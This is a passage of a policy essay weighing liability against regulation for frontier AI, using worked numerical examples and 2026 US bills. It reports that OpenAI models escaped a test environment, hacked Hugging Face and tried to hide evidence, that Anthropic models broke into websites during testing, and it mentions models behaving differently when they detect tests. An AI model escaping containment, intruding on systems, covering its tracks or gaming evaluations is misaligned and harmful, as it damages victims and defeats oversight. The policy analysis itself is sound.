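These figures are averages, so the penalty has to be larger if the regulator misses some violations. Under strict liability, it has to exceed $52m if the regulator catches half of all violations and $260m if it catches one in ten. California, New York and Illinois could together seek at most $17m from the Larkfield that ran no tests. Even if all three states were certain to catch it, $17m would be enough only in the last row, where courts make no mistakes.

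A penalty also works only for precautions that the regulator has thought of. After the assessment, the $10m monitoring system would prevent another $40m of expected harm, but under strict liability it would save Larkfield only $8m because Larkfield has limited assets. Larkfield would not buy the system unless the law required it or an insurer offered a large enough discount.

#### When nobody knows what a court will demand

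In a 1990 article in the *American Economic Review*, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave a different reason for using both regulation and liability, which economists had tended to treat as substitutes. Under negligence law, companies often can't be sure how much care a court will demand, and this uncertainty can lead them to take too little care or too much.

Larkfield could make either mistake even if it could pay any award and its victims could prove causation. The hurried $15m assessment leaves $140m of expected harm, but Larkfield will choose it over the full one if it thinks a court is less than 25% likely to call the hurried version careless. Larkfield could make the opposite mistake with the further test, which costs $30m and prevents only $10m of harm. A reasonable developer would skip that test, but Larkfield will run it to protect itself if it thinks a jury is more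 than 37.5% likely to wrongly blame it for leaving the test out.

A regulator can correct the first mistake by making the full assessment compulsory. In Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's analysis, the minimum standard should be lower than if regulation were used alone, because the threat of liability still pushes companies to do more. This suits AI because regulators would struggle to specify the ideal assessment but could list tests that no careful developer would omit.

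A minimum standard doesn't correct the second mistake. To stop Larkfield from running wasteful tests, the law would also have to give it some protection in court, such as a presumption that a developer who met the standard took reasonable care.

### A model of AI regulation, and its revision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of economics to AI. They assumed substantial uncertainty about the harm that a new algorithm might do to people other than its developer and users. They compared what developers would do under different policies with the social optimum, the best outcome for everyone once the harm to others counts. Neither requiring regulatory approval nor requiring tests was enough on its own to reach the optimum. When tests were cheap, requiring them and also making developers liable for the harm came close, even if limited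 liability capped how much developers could lose.

The combination does better because liability that is too weak to get Larkfield to test may still be strong enough to get it to use the results. If the law requires Larkfield to test but doesn't make it liable for attacks, it has no financial reason to repair any flaw it finds. If it is also strictly liable and its evaluators have found the flaw, a repair with a 75% chance of working would cut its expected loss from $40m to $10m, so it would pay up to $30m for the repair. That incentive is still too weak, since society would benefit from any repair that cost less than $150m, but many software repairs cost less than $30m.

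This is the most direct support in economic theory for the 2023 proposals that combined the two. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* presented the combination as a way to reduce the risks of AI without stifling innovation. But the result depends on testing being cheap, and a test can't reduce uncertainty much if the model behaves differently when it detects the test.

The economists have since changed their recommendation. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they take account of what different developers expect the risks to be, which a regulator can't observe. They find that Pigouvian taxes, which charge companies for the harm they do to others, much as strict liability does, can't achieve the best outcome.

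No single charge works for both a developer that underestimates the risk and one that judges it correctly. Suppose Larkfield could pay in full, but its managers thought the chance of an attack was 0.4% instead of 1%. They would treat a $20bn charge for an attack as an $80m expected cost, although the real expected harm is $200m. The charge would have to be $50bn to make them act as though they knew the true risk. But a developer with accurate beliefs would treat a $50bn charge as a $500m expected cost and might abandon a useful model.

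The new version instead proposes that the regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must try it in a sandbox, a restricted setting in which people can see what it does. After the trial, the regulator decides, based on what it learned, whether to allow the algorithm's public release or withdraw it. In the model, this policy achieves the social optimum.

The same three economists have moved from testing backed by liability to something closer to drug approval. The two versions don't flatly contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and the newer policy lets the regulator order an experiment before deciding. But neither result is much evidence on whether a real agency would have the staff, information and independence to make these decisions well, or whether a sandbox would contain the system being tested.

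### Centrepiece or gap-filler

The best-known exchange about AI liability began when van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that tort law has an important but secondary role. In Weil's summary, they saw it mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. They worried that tort law can't deal with very large harms, that courts adapt too slowly, that overconfident developers will ignore the threat of lawsuits, and that strict liability might hold back innovation.

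Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance because it directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks that other people bear. A jury also has more information than a regulator, because it decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, while a regulator has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong. Weil added that any other way of reducing AI risk also depends on an estimate of that risk, even if nobody writes the estimate down.

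Weil also argues that rules are good at making companies adopt known precautions but, like negligence liability, bad at making them look for new ones. According to Weil, van der Merwe and colleagues accept that strict liability is better at prompting that search.

Weil expects developers to adopt known precautions that are clearly worthwhile, even without a rule requiring them, if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Much of the dispute depends on whether this is true. Larkfield's assessment is clearly worthwhile, but strict liability doesn't get Larkfield to do it. Weil's claim holds for companies that could pay for the harm and judge the risk correctly. For other companies, a rule requiring the assessment adds to what liability achieves alone.

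Weil's answer is compulsory liability insurance, with the required amount rising with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get affordable cover from an insurer nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid". In practice it would work much like a licence, with an insurer deciding who gets one. The scheme also requires an assessment before deployment, because somebody would have to measure the capabilities that determine how much insurance a developer needs.

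Weil also wants legislatures to set the new liability rules, because judges would take too long to develop them. Liability changes developers' decisions only when they expect to have to pay, and they can't expect that under a rule that doesn't exist yet.

Both sides would use some liability and some supervision, but they disagree about which to rely on more. Weil concedes that developers may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for a foreign state, which might justify security rules and government help, and that publishing a model's weights may need direct regulation.

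The disagreement affects what legislators should prioritise. If liability is the main safeguard, they should spend their effort on strict liability, punitive damages and insurance, and a weak assessment law is tolerable. A weak assessment law becomes the main problem if liability only fills the gaps left by supervision. The Larkfield figures support the first view for rich developers whose victims can sue, and the second for developers that can't pay damages.

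### Benefits that developers don't collect

Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors Weil was answering, defends a negligence standard partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people, such as patients who recover thanks to a drug that a researcher found using an AI model.

Suppose Larkfield can pay in full for any harm it causes. It would earn $100m from its model before paying for the assessment, and other people would gain $200m that Larkfield can't charge for. Releasing the model after an assessment costs society $130m on average, made up of $50m for the assessment and $80m for the harm that remains. The total benefit is $300m, so Larkfield should release the model. Under strict liability, it would bear all $130m of the cost but earn only $100m, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, it wouldn't be liable for the remaining harm if it had taken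 proper care, so it would pay only for the assessment and release the model.

But negligence can lead a developer to release a model it should not. If other people would gain only $10m, the total benefit is $110m and Larkfield should not release the model. Under negligence it still would, because it would make $50m and its victims would bear the remaining harm.

Weil's answer is to charge developers for the harm and pay them separately for the benefits. In the first case, a subsidy of just over $30m would persuade Larkfield to release the model even under strict liability. Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, and Weil thinks that letting developers avoid paying for accidents is a poorly targeted way to add to them. But officials would have to estimate how much good a particular model will do for strangers, which seems at least as hard as estimating the harm, and Weil doubts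 that they can estimate the harm well.

Choosing a negligence standard makes supervision more important. Courts won't make a careful developer pay for harm that happens despite its precautions, so someone else has to decide whether that harm is acceptable. Ramakrishnan therefore doesn't want to leave frontier AI to the courts, and calls regulation before harm occurs "urgently required".

### The argument in Washington

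Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, believe existing liability laws would work better than new rules. AI executives signed a commitment to safety principles at the White House on September 29, and President Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

Bessent's description of creators as liable for whatever they build amounts to strict liability, which doesn't quite fit existing law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Victims would then have to prove negligence. Calo thinks negligence liability can still improve testing, as it has in computer security. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank,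 told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

The administration has also started to make demands that look like supervision. On October 9, its new Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. Because no statute backs the demand, a developer can't easily tell what counts as an incident or what happens if it doesn't disclose one.

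#### Bills and drafts

Senator Hawley, the Missouri Republican who co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, wants both new liability law and new supervision. At a hearing on September 30, described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said that people who recklessly make an AI agent should be responsible if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Senator Blumenthal also promoted another of Hawley's bills there, to set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI. Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

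Hawley wrote his liability bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democratic Senator Chris Murphy. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced it. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to the fullest account of its terms, the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

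The words "should have known" matter most for a skipped assessment. A developer that never tested its agent's hacking skills could hardly defend itself by claiming not to know about them, because an ordinary test would have revealed them. The bill would therefore make developers liable for such ignorance without requiring any particular assessment. A developer that tested its agent and added sensible safeguards would have a defence even if the agent later broke into a bank.

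Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. Wu (2026) wrote in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks the same day.

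The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill in July for legislators to adopt. It would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful systems, but only for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few companies have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to small businesses that can do little to test or repair the underlying model.

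| Proposal | Status | When the developer is liable | Effect of skipping an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, favoured by Bessent and Sacks | In force | Mostly when it was careless | Evidence of carelessness |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reported as introduced by October 1 | It lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known its agent could hack | Ignorance is no excuse |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 7 | Even if it took reasonable care | None |
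| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Template, July | When one of the most powerful systems causes catastrophic harm | None |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under negotiation in September | When it breaches a duty of care | Officials might block the release |

Like the RISE Act, the Hawley-Murphy bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

Under the CLAIM Act and the institute's bill, a developer would be strictly liable whether or not it had done an assessment. Victims would not have to argue about what the missing tests would have found, but managers who see no risk would have no new reason to test. Of the five, only the Senate draft would let the government stop an untested model before it hurt anybody. Congress could combine that power with strict liability.

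### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from the company's test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) identifies one of them as the advanced GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. According to 葉, about 1,200 AI agents took part and tried to steal data and hide the evidence. Anthropic later disclosed that three of its models had broken into three websites during testing.

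A duty to assess a model before release does not help much here. OpenAI was still testing the models, so it had not breached such a duty. Negligence per se, a presumption of defect and the loss of a liability cap would not apply if the only trigger was releasing a model without an assessment. The harm came from the testing itself, and a law that requires more tests of hacking ability could make such accidents more common unless it also requires developers to contain the models they test.

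California's SB 53 goes somewhat further, because it requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally. But a break-in at one company may not meet the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

#### Who would be liable

Ordinary liability law applies whether or not a model has been released, but it fits this case poorly. The federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a company whose AI agent acted on its own. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Weil is quoted as saying that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, the company would be liable, but the law treats an AI agent very differently. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would hold companies responsible for what their systems do.

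Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI's developers had not anticipated the escape, and Calo thinks the company could rely on the lack of precedent in its defense. That defense would be much harder for the next developer, because such escapes are now known to happen. Hugging Face might also have trouble recovering damages if its losses, such as the cost of investigating the break-in, were purely economic. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's systems and covering its tracks seems to fit that description.

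Strict liability would be simpler because nobody would need to decide whether the testing environment had been secure enough. Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI's models caused its losses. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

But no liability rule works if the victim doesn't sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that the company would not take legal action for now, and asked policymakers to think about the law instead. Even a company with a strong case might make that choice, because a lawsuit would be slow and expensive, and an AI company may have many reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Under Shavell's third test, this reluctance to sue favours supervision.

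Public authorities have been more active. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, and California's attorney general then served his subpoena in September. The attorneys general may be able to use existing consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately.

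Supervision also has gaps, because an authority can't investigate an escape it never hears about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that American state laws may be badly equipped for incidents like this one and that the European reporting duty also has important limits. It points to two other cases that came to light later, one involving RubyGems in May 2026 and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

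#### Moving the assessment earlier

The obvious fix is to require an assessment before the dangerous stage of development as well as before release. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use. A developer has to test a model to learn whether testing it is safe, but it can limit the risk by working in stages. It can check the test environment with older models first, keep the new model on a network with no connection to the internet, and give it hacking tools only after less risky tests have gone well.

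Suppose Larkfield's tests carried a 0.1% chance of an escape that would do $5bn of harm. Testing would then add $5m of expected harm, which is small beside the $120m that the assessment prevents. An isolated network that removed the danger for $1m would clearly be worth buying. If victims always sued, Larkfield would buy it under strict liability, because it would save Larkfield $4m on average. If only one victim in five sued, the network would reduce Larkfield's expected liability by just $1m, the same as its cost, so Larkfield would have no financial reason to buy it. A rule requiring isolation would apply whether or not victims sued.
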